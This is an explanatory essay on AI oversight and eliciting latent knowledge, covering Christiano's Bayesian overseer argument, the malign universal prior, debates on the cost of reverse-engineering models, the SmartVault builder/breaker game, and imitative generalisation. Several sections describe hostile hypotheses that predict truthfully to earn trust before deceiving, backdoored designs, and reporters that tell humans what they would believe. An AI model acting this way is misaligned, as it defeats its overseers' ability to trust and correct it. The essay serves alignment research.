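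Christiano hopes an explanation of this kind will be simpler exactly when people, on reflection, would believe that the matrix describes reality. If people would be unsure, he hopes the Bayesian will end up unsure too. He calls the discussion "pretty speculative", but says it matches his sense of what reasonable Bayesian reasoning should do and makes him much more optimistic.

### The argument in bits

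One way to measure a hypothesis's simplicity is to count the bits, or binary digits, needed to write it down. Mark Xu describes the purest version of this approach, the Solomonoff prior, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The prior gives every program a weight proportional to 2^−K, where K is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Good predictions can make up for a model's long description. Suppose f takes 500 bits to describe, and its forecasts for 1,000 yes/no questions gave the actual outcomes a geometric average probability of 0.8. Then f gave the whole record a probability of 0.8^1000, while guessing would give it 0.5^1000. On average, f gains log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.678 bits, per question, for a total of about 678 bits. Subtracting the 500 bits for its length leaves f 178 bits ahead, so the odds favor it over guessing by 2^178 to 1. At the same average,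 f would have drawn level with guessing after about 740 questions.

Now suppose the coincidence explanation of f's success takes 500 bits to describe and the real-pattern explanation takes 450. Both make the record equally probable, so by Bayes' rule the posterior odds equal the prior odds, which favour the real-pattern explanation by 2^50 to 1, about a quadrillion to one.

The factor of 2^50 comes entirely from the prior. More forecasts of the same kind wouldn't change it, because both explanations would fit them equally well. If the coincidence explanation had taken 400 bits, 50 fewer than its rival, the prior would have favored it by the same factor. The lengths of the explanations also depend on the language the overseer writes its hypotheses in. A language with a short word for "log determinant" and no word for "bank" could easily change a comparison by tens of bits.

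### A reasoner that designs another

People sometimes trust a program that has almost no track record. Christiano's example is an automated mathematician that announces only theorems whose proofs pass a proof checker. Its programmer would expect the theorems to be correct because of how the program works, and a few tests would be enough to catch coding mistakes. Similarly, a trained agent might use learned reasoning to choose a new strategy and adopt it with little or no testing.

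Suppose f designs a new reasoner, g. An outsider trusts g because they trust f, and f expects g to work. If the overseer already dominates f, it knows whatever justified f in expecting this. It can then add f's knowledge to its own and turn to g, facing the original problem again from a slightly better position. Christiano is tentatively optimistic about this case and says he worries much more about opaque computations that "just work".

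This optimism is justified only if f has reasons for choosing g. If f picks g because of a habit that training happened to reward, there are no reasons to recover, and the overseer has to judge the habit by its track record, as it did with the matrix.

### Claims that nobody can check

Some of Ramanujan's intuitions led to theorems that others later proved. In an online exchange with the computer engineer Wei Dai, Christiano discussed the case where the same intuitions also suggest claims that nobody can check. He thinks an overseer can rely on an intuition simply because it has worked, and a person in HCH can ask "has this process usually given true statements?" like any other subquestion. The overseer has to do more only when the intuition reflects further facts that the old data can't confirm.

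Two hypotheses fit the old data equally well. The process may always give true statements, or it may give them only where the overseer can check. The overseer can choose between them only by their prior probabilities. Christiano thinks the overseer can extend its trust to the new claims if the first hypothesis has the higher prior.

Dai replied that "true only where I can check" might keep a probability of almost 50%. That seemed unsafe to him, especially in a scheme like amplification that depends on many such judgements, and he asked whether the probability had to be negligible. Christiano asked where the 50% came from. On a prior based on length, "true always" and "true only where I can check" would be about equally likely only if they were about equally long, but the second adds a condition that takes extra bits to state. If it takes 10 bits, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of "true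 always".

Even these odds don't remove Dai's worry about repetition. Suppose the overseer relies on a thousand different processes, and each has an independent 1 in 1,025 chance of going wrong where nobody can check. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − (1024/1025)^1000, or about 62%. Bringing this below 1% would take 17 bits instead of 10. Relying on one process a thousand times is safer, because a single hypothesis covers all its claims, and the chance that it is wrong stays at about 0.1%.

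Christiano also replied that an error of this sort is probably not catastrophic. A mistaken hunch about number theory may waste some effort, but it doesn't tend to be wrong where errors do the most damage. He thinks catastrophe becomes likely only when the process is trying to cause it, for example by giving true statements to earn trust that it will later exploit. The overseer then has to find what is going on inside the process that its statements don't reveal.

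Dominance is supposed to cover this case. In one of Christiano's examples, a program proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor. If the program has the information that the backdoor will work, an overseer that dominates the program has it too. However, we can't tell from a good record that the overseer dominates the program, since a process that is earning trust also has a good record. The overseer needs evidence from inside the process, which requires a bridge.

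The vault example also shows that errors can be dangerous even without deception. If the overseer is wrong about even a few plans, the search for the best-rated video will tend to find them. Christiano's reply therefore has to cover the search as well.

### Out-predicting hostile hypotheses

The Solomonoff prior gives some weight to every program, and Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that some of these programs may be hostile. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a setting where this would matter. People feed a predictor based on this prior a stream of bits from a sensor and ask it to predict the next ones. Those bits will come from a person who is about to spend a year thinking in a sealed room, so a good prediction would give people the result of that year's thought immediately.

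An honest program for this task describes the laws of physics and then specifies the sensor's location. A hostile program describes some other simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings realise that someone may be using the Solomonoff prior to make important decisions, so they output the correct bits until a decision depends on them, and then output whatever serves their aims. The prior contains every program, so it includes hostile ones even if nobody puts them there on purpose.

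The hostile program could even have more weight than the honest one. Locating the sensor takes up nearly all of the honest program's length, because the sensor could be almost anywhere. The beings can save bits by considering only sensors that feed into important decisions. Suppose this saves them 60 bits, while their universe and its output take 10 bits more to describe than ours. The hostile program would then be 50 bits shorter, and the prior would give it 2^50 times as much weight. Both programs predict equally well until the beings act, so data from before then can't change this ratio.

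Researchers still dispute the argument. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes the objection that the Solomonoff prior is a sound way to reason, so if it gives serious weight to the possibility that such beings control its observations, people should too, and nobody is under attack. Its writer once held this view but has moved some way towards Christiano's. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether the argument makes sense at all.

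Christiano later suggested that a universal overseer could solve the problem for systems that learn models of the world and use them to plan, much as the vault's system does. The beings gain their advantage by knowing that sensors behind important decisions deserve extra weight. An overseer that dominates them knows this too and can write it into a new prior. In the example, the honest program gets the same 60 bits back, which leaves the hostile program 10 bits behind, with odds of 1,024 to 1 against it. More generally, the overseer's prior would be at least as good as any the beings could use, so their predictions shouldn't beat the overseer's. The overseer could also screen out hostile models directly, because if a model contains beings with a plan, an overseer that dominates the model knows about the plan.

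Odds of 1,024 to 1 would not be comfortable here, because someone is trying to cause the error. The first false bit that a hostile program outputs exposes it, but people may use that bit to decide whether to carry out a dangerous plan.

The proposal also needs a universal overseer to supply a safe prior, but the argument that a Bayesian can be universal assumes that the Bayesian already has a safe prior. Building overseers in stages, with each supplying the prior for a slightly more capable one, may avoid this circularity. The first overseer would still need a prior that people had some other reason to trust.

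### What the argument assumes

The argument lacks a formal account of the reasoning it describes, and Christiano says he doesn't have one that really applies to this setting. Textbook Bayesians know every consequence of their hypotheses at once, so they would be certain from the start that f's calculation respects its constraints, which is a mathematical fact about f. They would have no need to explain this fact, so they would give the real-pattern explanation no credit for explaining it. The comparison makes sense only for a reasoner that can be uncertain about what a program does and learn by working it out.

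A document from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, suggests an easy starting point: write claims about programs in a formal language, then design a method for assigning them probabilities. Logical inductors do something like this, but their guarantees concern the long run and don't determine what a reasoner with a fixed computing budget should believe today. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a further obstacle. A reasoner inside the world can't hold a complete description of that world, because its models have to fit inside it, whereas standard Bayesian theory assumes that one of the hypotheses under consideration is true.

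Real overseers will also contain networks trained by gradient descent, which may not behave like careful Bayesians. Commenters discussed the size of this gap under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about a method that needs the several most probable models, not just one. One accepted that gradient descent must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but didn't think this would give it the error bounds of true Bayesian reasoning. Another suggested that training repeatedly from different random starting points might produce something like the most probable models. An overseer that kept both the "true always" and "true only where I can check" models could see where they disagree and be careful there.

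The prior also has to favour true explanations. In the vault, one bridge labels part of the predictor's calculation as the position of the diamond, and a rival bridge labels another part as the position where people would believe it to be. The two agree in every case that people have checked correctly. Christiano hopes that the true bridge is simpler, but the predictor has to model the camera closely to make its predictions, so the rival might be just as simple.

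Finally, finding a bridge must be no harder than finding the model was. Christiano has a stronger reason to hope so for the physics simulation than for the matrix, because the physics had to explain facts about people and so already contains part of the bridge to them. The matrix only had to forecast the market, and Christiano offers only the same hope for its other rows. Gradient descent found the model by reducing an error a little at each step, but an overseer trying to work out what an unlabelled row means may have no such error to guide the search.

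## The view that understanding a model costs more than training it

If no error signal guides the search for what a model's parts mean, that search may take far more computation than training did. An overseer could then be universal in principle but require too much computation for anyone to use. This doubt goes back to Zhu's 2019 question about Ramanujan.

### Ramanujan's intuition

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Zhu retells a puzzle that Ramanujan solved. A street has houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500, and the house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. The task is to find n and x. The answer, n = 288 and x = 204, is easy to check, since the numbers from 1 to 203 and those from 205 to 288 both add up to 20,706.

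Ramanujan gave his answer as a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on. This solved the puzzle for streets of every length at once, and the reason it works is easy to see afterwards. The condition on the house numbers is n(n + 1) = 2x², which rearranges to (2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1. The ratio of 2n + 1 to 2x must therefore be very close to √2. Cutting off the continued fraction for √2 at successive points gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29 and so on, and every second one, starting with 3/2, solves the puzzle. The fraction 17/12 gives a street of 8 houses with x = 6, and 577/408 gives the street of 288.

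This derivation takes a few lines once someone has thought of continued fractions. When a friend asked Ramanujan how he had thought of them, he said he knew as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one.

Zhu imagines an AI theorem prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. If HCH is ascription universal, it should dominate this prover. HCH reasons in explicit steps, and Zhu accepts that such steps are enough to check results. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them. But Zhu knows of no later mathematician who reasoned as Ramanujan did, and sees no reason why explicit steps should reproduce Ramanujan's intuition.

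The difference matters most for claims that nobody has proved yet. Suppose the prover assigns a conjecture a probability of 0.95. HCH has no proof to check and, reasoning from scratch, might assign it 0.6. An observer who knows the prover's record would move towards 0.95 after seeing both numbers, so HCH would not dominate the prover. Such claims can stay open for a long time. In 2011 and 2012, researchers were still discovering that passing comments in Ramanujan's writings were deep results in number theory.

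Zhu accepts that HCH may not need to reproduce the intuition. On Christiano's view, HCH could trust the prover because of its track record and also give an estimate near 0.95. But the track record doesn't contain the other facts the prover may have used to reach its estimate, so the overseer has to look inside the prover to find them.

### What reverse engineering might cost

Wei Dai guessed, in a comment on Zhu's question, that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the prover, working out how and why it succeeds, and then reason in the same way. Dai thought this was plausible but didn't see why it should be quick. The prover's algorithms may be tangled, and explaining why they work may require theory that nobody has developed. For instance, a prover has to choose which unfinished proofs to pursue, so in effect it estimates how likely unproved statements are to be true. HCH might need a good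 theory of how to make such estimates before it could recognise the prover's calculation as an approximation.

Christiano hoped that an overseer could keep up with a computation of N steps on a budget of kN steps, for some constant k. Dai thought the budget might well have to grow faster than N, and perhaps faster than any fixed power of N. The table shows how much this matters for a million-step computation on a machine that does a million steps per second.

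| Cost of understanding N steps | Steps needed when N is a million | Time needed | Effect of doubling N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10N | 10 million | 10 seconds | 2 times the cost |
| N² | 1 trillion | about 11.6 days | 4 times the cost |
| N^(log₂ N) | about 10^120 | far longer than the age of the universe | about 2 trillion times the cost |

The last row is an example where the compute required grows faster than any fixed power of N. A tenfold overhead is a lot for a developer with competitors, but it stays tenfold however large the model becomes. A quadratic overhead multiplies the compute by a million for a computation of a million steps and by a trillion for one of a trillion steps, and training a large model takes many more steps than that.

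Dai suggested that understanding a model might take more work than training it, but did not try to prove that it must. Working backwards from an output is sometimes hopeless. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person who writes some text and encrypts it. An equally clever observer who sees only the encrypted version would need exponentially long to recover the text, but an overseer with a record of the whole calculation could read the text as it was before encryption. Access to the inside of a computation can therefore save an enormous amount of work, but only if the overseer recognises what it is looking at, and the useful information in a trained network is unlikely to be in plain English.

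The number of steps can also be a poor measure of how hard a computation is to understand. A program that adds up a million numbers takes about a million steps, but a reader can understand it from one line of code. The difficulty may depend more on how many separate ideas the computation uses. Training sets each of a large network's billions of parameters individually, so the network might contain a few ideas used many times or a huge number of small ones. Only measuring how much work it takes to explain real networks can show which is closer to the truth.

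Another commenter on Zhu's question suggested a weaker requirement, in which the overseer labels as problematic any computation it can't understand within kN steps and accepts only the rest. This keeps the overseer within its step limit, but it may mean rejecting the prover's best ideas, much as the vault's owner loses the predictor's extra skill by refusing every plan that people can't follow.

### Programming by small nudges

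Dai's other argument is about training. If the overseer understands everything the model does and scores it on that basis, each step of gradient descent moves the model a little towards what the overseer scored highly. The overseer has in effect written a program through many small adjustments. Dai pointed out that such an overseer could probably write the program more efficiently in other ways, such as with ordinary programming methods adapted to neural networks.

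For example, someone who knows how to sort a list of names can write the method in ten lines of code, and would gain nothing by training a network on thousands of sorted lists. Gradient descent is useful for tasks like recognising dog breeds because nobody knows how to write a program for them.

Dai saw a few ways to respond. Amplification might have less to do with machine learning than it seems. Training might eventually go beyond small local adjustments, in which case the comparison with nudging would fail. Or researchers might have to find a way to keep a model safe without the overseer understanding everything it does.

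He later explained what the argument would mean for competitiveness. Programming by nudges is very restricted, so it should perform worse than less restricted methods, including AI systems that design better AI systems however they like. Those methods presumably perform worse than machine learning without safety restrictions, since otherwise machine learning wouldn't be the standard to beat. If amplification is programming by nudges, it is very unlikely to match ordinary learned models.

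The weak point of this view is its assumption that an overseer who understands a program could have written it. The house puzzle is a counterexample, because many people who can follow the derivation would never have thought of continued fractions. Similarly, gradient descent could find a useful change that the overseer works out only afterwards. Christiano's careful Bayesian works this way, since it examines programs that already exist.

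The overseer would still have to do all this reading. Suppose a training run makes 100,000 updates to the parameters, and reading the whole network takes as much work as 1,000 updates. Reading it after every update would multiply the work of the run by about a thousand. Reading it after every thousandth update would only double the work, but the overseer would skip 999 updates between readings. Reading only the parameters that had changed would save little, because a typical update changes nearly all of them slightly. Dai's argument therefore depends again on how much work reverse engineering takes, with the added difficulty that the model keeps changing.

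### Gradient descent against science

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues stated the sceptics' case more carefully in the report that introduced the SmartVault. They use a game between a "builder", who proposes a way to train an honest AI system, and a "breaker", who describes a situation in which that method would fail. The builder can argue that the situation makes no sense or that the method would work there, and otherwise has to propose something new. The breaker's situation doesn't have to be likely, because the aim is a method that works whatever future models are like.

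In the vault example, the builder wants to train a reporter, an extra part of the predictor that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The builder hopes to get a direct translator, which reports the information the predictor holds, but training could instead produce a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the video. Both score equally well wherever people can check the answers.

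The builder therefore suggests having one person operate the vault, try to fool a human observer, and supply the labels. Imagine that the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses flaw 9. The observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that checks every flaw a person could think of, as far as its computing power allows. This reporter does as well as an honest one in training, but it would miss an attack that uses a fact about transistors that no person knows.

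The builder next proposes teaching people the missing facts. AI assistants would help them with "doing science", which here covers any ordinary way of learning about the world, from reading books to running experiments. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that methods like debate and amplification succeed, so the assistants honestly report what they find. People who learn the fact about transistors can then plan attacks that use it and label those attacks correctly.

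The breaker answers that gradient descent may be more efficient than science. Gradient descent keeps a change to the parameters if it lowers the error, whereas people doing science make changes they understand. There is no reason to expect the two processes to need the same effort to produce the same knowledge, and either could be more efficient for a particular kind of knowledge. Where gradient descent is more efficient, training assistants that can teach people all the knowledge in the predictor might take much more computation than training the predictor.

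Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shape a protein folds into. They think it very plausible that training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does would cost significantly more than training a more powerful future version of AlphaFold. If so, the best way to make progress in biology might be to train large networks on biological data, and people might know nothing about these networks except that their predictions are good.

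The breaker can now describe a reporter that defeats the builder's plan. Suppose the predictor takes 100 units of computation to train, the developers are willing to use 20 more, and teaching people everything the predictor has learned would take 1,000. The extra 20 are enough for only some of the teaching. The reporter learns to give the answers that these better-informed people would give, and it gets full marks in training because the same people supplied the labels. But the vault's system may find a plan that relies on something the people never learned. The reporter would then answer, as those people would, that the diamond is safe.

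The example shows that this failure is possible, but not how likely it is. Christiano and colleagues also think science might well succeed if an AI system understood the world through some deeper theory of physics, because people could trace how the new theory gives rise to the objects they already know. They worry more about messy knowledge that doesn't fit into any neat theory.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also accepts that a builder might defeat the counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can learn, but it offers no way to show this. A breaker could answer "no" every time the builder asked whether people could learn a fact in a particular way, and the builder would have to find a contradiction in those answers. The breaker can answer "no" as long as nobody has ruled out that people would fail, so the answer is not evidence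 that they would. The builder's next proposal is imitative generalisation, which would use gradient descent itself to search for the beliefs that people should adopt.

### Why Christiano appears on both sides

Christiano wrote the optimistic argument of 2019 and also co-wrote this counterexample. In between, he looked for obstacles to debate and amplification, and came to think that the most severe ones remain even if both methods work as intended. ARC's worst-case standard also made his earlier argument harder to defend. The hope that finding a bridge is about as easy as finding the model might be right in most cases, but a breaker needs only one case where it is wrong.

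The two positions are closer than they look because they assume different access to the model. In the 2019 argument, the overseer can inspect the learned program, whereas in the counterexample people try to learn the same things by studying the world, without reading the predictor. Christiano and colleagues then consider what people could gain by reading it. They imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the code, a computer powerful enough to run it, and a program that turns the results into video. Discovering the rules of the simulation unaided might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, people might need only a few years to work out which parts of it correspond to everyday objects, and the right answer might "click into place" once they found it.

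This is much the same as Christiano's hope in 2019, but by 2021 he and his colleagues were no longer satisfied with it. They wanted to describe a procedure by which people would recognise the right correspondence for any model. People might never have time to carry it out, but describing it could help to define a training target for the reporter. Without such a description, they thought their original problem remained, because they would have a model that predicts well but their search for a reporter might find a human simulator.

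### Checking a proof that nobody understands

An overseer might not need to understand how an AI system reached a result if it can check the result itself. In November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

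A small program called the kernel does this checking. It has versions in several programming languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct. Several independent checkers had accepted it, and two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files passed and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

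Alpöge didn't fully understand the proof himself. He had chosen the approach, but Claude supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he warned that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". This is close to the situation Zhu imagined. The kernel confirms that the chain works at that length, but it doesn't show how Claude arrived at the number.

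Checking also took little compute. The kernel goes through the proof step by step, so its work grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length, the kind of overhead Christiano hoped for. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that compiling the original files takes 21 hours on a powerful machine.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that they published a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Volunteers had already tried deleting code that the final theorem didn't use, but ITHome reports that this could remove only about 8%. Sernau instead expanded the definitions to turn the proof into one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications, and condensed it again. Some parts needed new arguments. Claude wrote all the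 code. The checkers accepted the result, but no mathematician had read all of it when it came out.

The shortening suggests that the size of what an AI system first finds is a poor guide to how hard it will be to understand. The original length was also misleading because formalizing a proof in Lean can make it much longer. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of the theorem, which mathematicians had studied for three decades, became 13 million lines in Lean.

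People can also come to understand an AI's work quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI released a 49-page AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts had unpacked it by the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) later that month. One of them, Maksym Radziwiłł, has since said he can summarise the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

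The full proof is taking longer. Two days after the proof's release, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, but it still relied on thirteen statements not proved in ordinary mathematical language. By the start of December he had explained the central argument in 15 steps, and others had produced explanations of 1,155 and 1,687 pages with a great deal of AI help. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* notes that there had been no complete independent human review. AI assistants did help people do science here, much faster than unaided mathematicians could have. But the assistants had a complete, checked proof to work from, whereas an overseer of the vault would have only the predictor's parameters and its calculations.

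The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not done so. This is a serious complaint about mathematics as a human activity, but it matters less to someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true, since the checkers have determined that.

The vault's owner can't use a checker in the same way. Mathematicians had already written an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, and the rules for proving it were fixed. Nobody has an exact statement of "the diamond is still on the pedestal" in terms of the predictor's parameters. Writing one would require building the bridge, and how much work that takes is the point in dispute. The predictor also produces a video with no proof to check. And a checker confirms only the statement it is given, while an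 overseer may need to find a danger that nobody thought to ask about, such as a hidden backdoor in a computer design.

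## The view that gradient descent should search for what humans ought to believe

One worry is that gradient descent learns some things far more efficiently than science can. In response, *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposes using gradient descent to search for the beliefs that would let people predict as well as the model does. People could then adopt those beliefs, and might not have to rediscover what the model has learned. Barnes later called this approach imitative generalisation.

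### Why a network's own prior is the wrong one

Every learner has a prior, even if nobody chose it. Many different networks would fit the same training data, and which one training produces depends on the network's design, how the optimiser moves through the parameters, and techniques such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Together these act as a prior. Christiano objects that this prior is nothing like the beliefs of a person who had studied the same data. For example, it does not penalise the rule that a picture with snow in it shows a husky.

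With enough data, the choice among universal priors stops mattering. A prior P is universal if, for every computable prior Q, there is a constant c > 0 such that P(x) > cQ(x) for all data x. If c is 2^−100, for example, P can never fall more than 100 bits behind Q, however much data arrives. But 100 bits can decide a question when data are scarce, and past data may provide very little evidence about a new kind of question.

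The safety problem comes from how a universal prior compensates for a poor programming language. Christiano imagines a clumsy language in which every character has to appear ten times, so a 1,000-character program takes 10,000. Suppose an interpreter for a better language takes 100 characters before this repetition, and so 1,000 in the clumsy language. The original program can then follow in the better language, for a total of 2,000 characters. The clumsy prior therefore favors a hypothesis that first sets up a better prior and then uses it.

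Christiano suspects that the simplest good priors are agents that reason about what to expect because they are trying to predict well. Such an agent might generalise badly to questions that nobody can check. It might also predict well only until people rely on it, like the hostile programs in the Solomonoff prior. He proposes starting from a prior that people would endorse on reflection and that is good enough that no agent inside it could do better. He thinks it is unclear how much this matters for real networks, and the argument that they contain such agents is theoretical. But the husky example, which doesn't involve such agents, is reason enough to want a better prior.

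### Notes for a forecaster

Let D be a set of past questions with known answers, such as forecasts from the last few years, and let D* be a set of new questions about the coming years. If both sets are small, a person can study D and use what they learn to answer the questions in D* without machine learning.

If D* is large, the person can answer a random sample of it, and a network can learn to imitate those answers and answer the rest. The network still has its strange prior, but this does much less harm than before, because only the person has to generalize from the past to the future. The network trains on a random sample of the same questions it will face.

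The difficult case is when D is also too large for a person to study. Christiano's answer is to give the person some notes, Z, which might contain a few models for extending trends, some background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. The person never has to look at more than one example at a time. They only have to say how plausible the notes are on their face, which gives Prior(Z), and how likely an answer y is for a question x if the notes are true, which gives P(y | x, Z). The procedure then runs as follows:

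1. A network f(y | x, Z) learns to imitate the person's answers under different notes, and another network learns to imitate their judgements of plausibility.
2. An optimiser looks for the notes Z* with the highest value of log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), where the sum runs over all the examples in D.
3. People take Z* as given and answer a random sample of D*.
4. A final network learns to imitate these answers and gives the rest.

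The imitation and the search happen at the same time, since f has to be accurate only for notes close to the ones the optimiser is currently considering. One commenter asked what would stop f from learning facts about D itself. Christiano replied that this would not improve f's predictions, because f is trained only to predict what a person who accepts the notes Z would say. A fact about D can improve the score only if it is in the notes, where it changes that person's answer.

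The score is easier to follow in bits, with the signs reversed so that lower is better. Suppose people put the odds against notes A at about a trillion to one, which adds 40 bits to the score. With these notes, they give the right answer a probability of about 81% on average, a loss of 0.3 bits per example. Notes B are simpler, and the odds against them are about a thousand to one, which adds 10 bits. But with notes B, the average probability of the right answer falls to about 71%, a loss of 0.5 bits per example.

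| Notes | Cost of the prior | Loss per example | Total for 100 examples | Total for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 bits | 0.3 bits | 70 bits | 340 bits |
| B | 10 bits | 0.5 bits | 60 bits | 510 bits |

B scores better on 100 examples and A on 1,000, with the lead changing at 150. People's first impressions therefore matter a lot when data are scarce and less as data accumulate. But if two sets of notes predict equally well, only the prior separates them. For example, if people find a wolf-like description of a husky a million times more plausible than the snow rule, and both predict equally well, the description keeps its initial 20-bit lead however much data is added.

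Christiano also wanted notes to express uncertainty. For example, they might give the number of people infected by each person with a new disease as between 2 and 3. The prior term then measures how far the notes depart from what people believed beforehand. If people had thought any number from 0 to 8 equally likely, the penalty is 3 bits for narrowing the range to between 2 and 3, and about 6.3 bits for narrowing it to between 2.4 and 2.5. The more precise estimate is therefore better only if it improves predictions enough to offset the larger penalty.

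### Huskies on grass

Barnes illustrates the procedure with her husky example. D is the set of labelled photographs, in which every husky is on snow, and D* is the unlabelled set, in which some huskies are on grass. The labellers know what dogs are but can't name all the breeds. The optimiser searches for a description of the breeds that the labellers find plausible and that would have led them to the right labels in D. Since they expect a breed's name to refer to the animal and not to the background, the search should settle on something like "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". A labeller who has this description can then look at a photograph of a husky on grass and say how likely the dog is to be a husky.

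Asking people directly for the probability of a description or label wouldn't work well, so Barnes would have them compare two at a time and would train the networks on those comparisons. She admits that the procedure is unnecessary for dogs, because a field guide would be enough. It becomes useful when no guide exists and the examples are too many or too subtle for people to write one.

A simpler plan would be to train a system to make predictions and explain them, penalising explanations that seem suspicious. Barnes objects that nothing would tie the explanation to the reasoning behind the prediction. For example, the system could identify huskies by the snow but cite their ears in its explanation. In imitative generalisation, people use the notes to make predictions, so notes that don't improve those predictions score badly.

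The procedure doesn't guarantee that the final network will always give acceptable answers. Suppose each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being catastrophic, and the network learns from 1,000 answers and then gives 10,000 more. It has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed with commenters that training bounds only the average quality of the answers. He replied that people can start looking for rare failures only once they have a way to tell good answers from bad, which the notes would provide. *Notes on Learning the Prior* raises the related worry that a network might imitate people only as a means to some other end, and finds no strong argument that the procedure prevents this.

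### Searching through text instead of weights

This method is useless to a developer with competitors if finding good notes takes much more computation than training a predictor. Christiano expected the search to look harder than ordinary training and left it as a problem for machine learning research. It is hard to make small, smooth changes to text the way gradient descent does to parameters. Christiano suggested having people propose notes or changes to notes, training a model to imitate their proposals, and searching among the model's outputs. Language models can now make such proposals themselves, and several recent experiments compare this kind of search with training a model's weights.

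*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) improves a language model's written instructions without changing its weights. The model attempts some tasks, and a language model is then given the attempts, including the reasoning and any error messages, and writes a revised instruction. The method keeps the revision if it does better on a small batch of tasks. It also keeps several instructions that are each best on at least one task, so that the search doesn't get stuck improving a single one. GRPO, the method used for comparison, adjusts the weights using only a numerical score for each attempt. On six tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA's instructions beat GRPO with 24,000 attempts by 6% on average and by up to 20%, while using up to 35 times fewer attempts.

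The result looks much like the notes Christiano had in mind. Agrawal and colleagues also evolved instructions for GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model. The model was part of a system that answers questions by searching documents twice, and it started with a one-line instruction to produce a query. The evolved version includes a warning that the first search usually covers only one part of the question. According to this version, if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the second search should be about the region. Anyone can read this and judge whether it is sensible.

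But the instructions are short because GPT-4.1 Mini had already learned what a parish is through gradient descent on an enormous amount of text. Qwen3 had also been through this kind of training before the comparison began, so GRPO added only a little to it. The experiment shows that text can be an efficient way to direct the knowledge a model already has, but it doesn't show that text could replace that knowledge.

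Singhal, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-ERM*, come closer to comparing readable hypotheses with weights, because they train their network from scratch. They gave GPT-5 labelled examples of a hidden rule and asked for a short Python program that follows it. They showed GPT-5 100 examples, used another 100 to pick the best of up to five programs, and tested that program on 10,000 more. For comparison, they trained a network of about 1.4 billion parameters on 200 examples. The network got every training example right on every task.

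| Rule, for inputs of length 100 | Network trained from scratch | Program from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s in ten hidden positions odd? | 50.3% | 100% |
| Is the number prime? | 90.3% | exact at any length |
| Is it prime, when no wrong answer ends in an obvious digit? | 58.8% | exact at any length |
| Are two kinds of brackets correctly matched? | 51.4% | 80.1% |
| Is a scrambled version of the input odd or even, in a certain sense? | 49.8% | 50.1% |

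The prime number example is almost the same as the husky one. The network did well by treating numbers ending in 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 or 8 as not prime, and did little better than guessing when the researchers removed that clue. GPT-5 wrote a standard test for primes. The two rules did not differ greatly in how well they fit the data, but a mathematician would have believed GPT-5's.

The ten hidden positions show why text can need so little data. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten positions out of 100, so identifying the right one takes about 44 bits. Each example rules out roughly half of the wrong choices, so a few dozen more than 44 examples would almost certainly leave only the right one. Gradient descent can't use this information, because a choice that is nearly right predicts no better than chance and gives the optimiser no slope to follow. A smaller network of about 76 million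 parameters still failed after training on 100,000 examples. In one recorded attempt on shorter inputs, GPT-5 switched from simple guesses to solving the examples as simultaneous equations.

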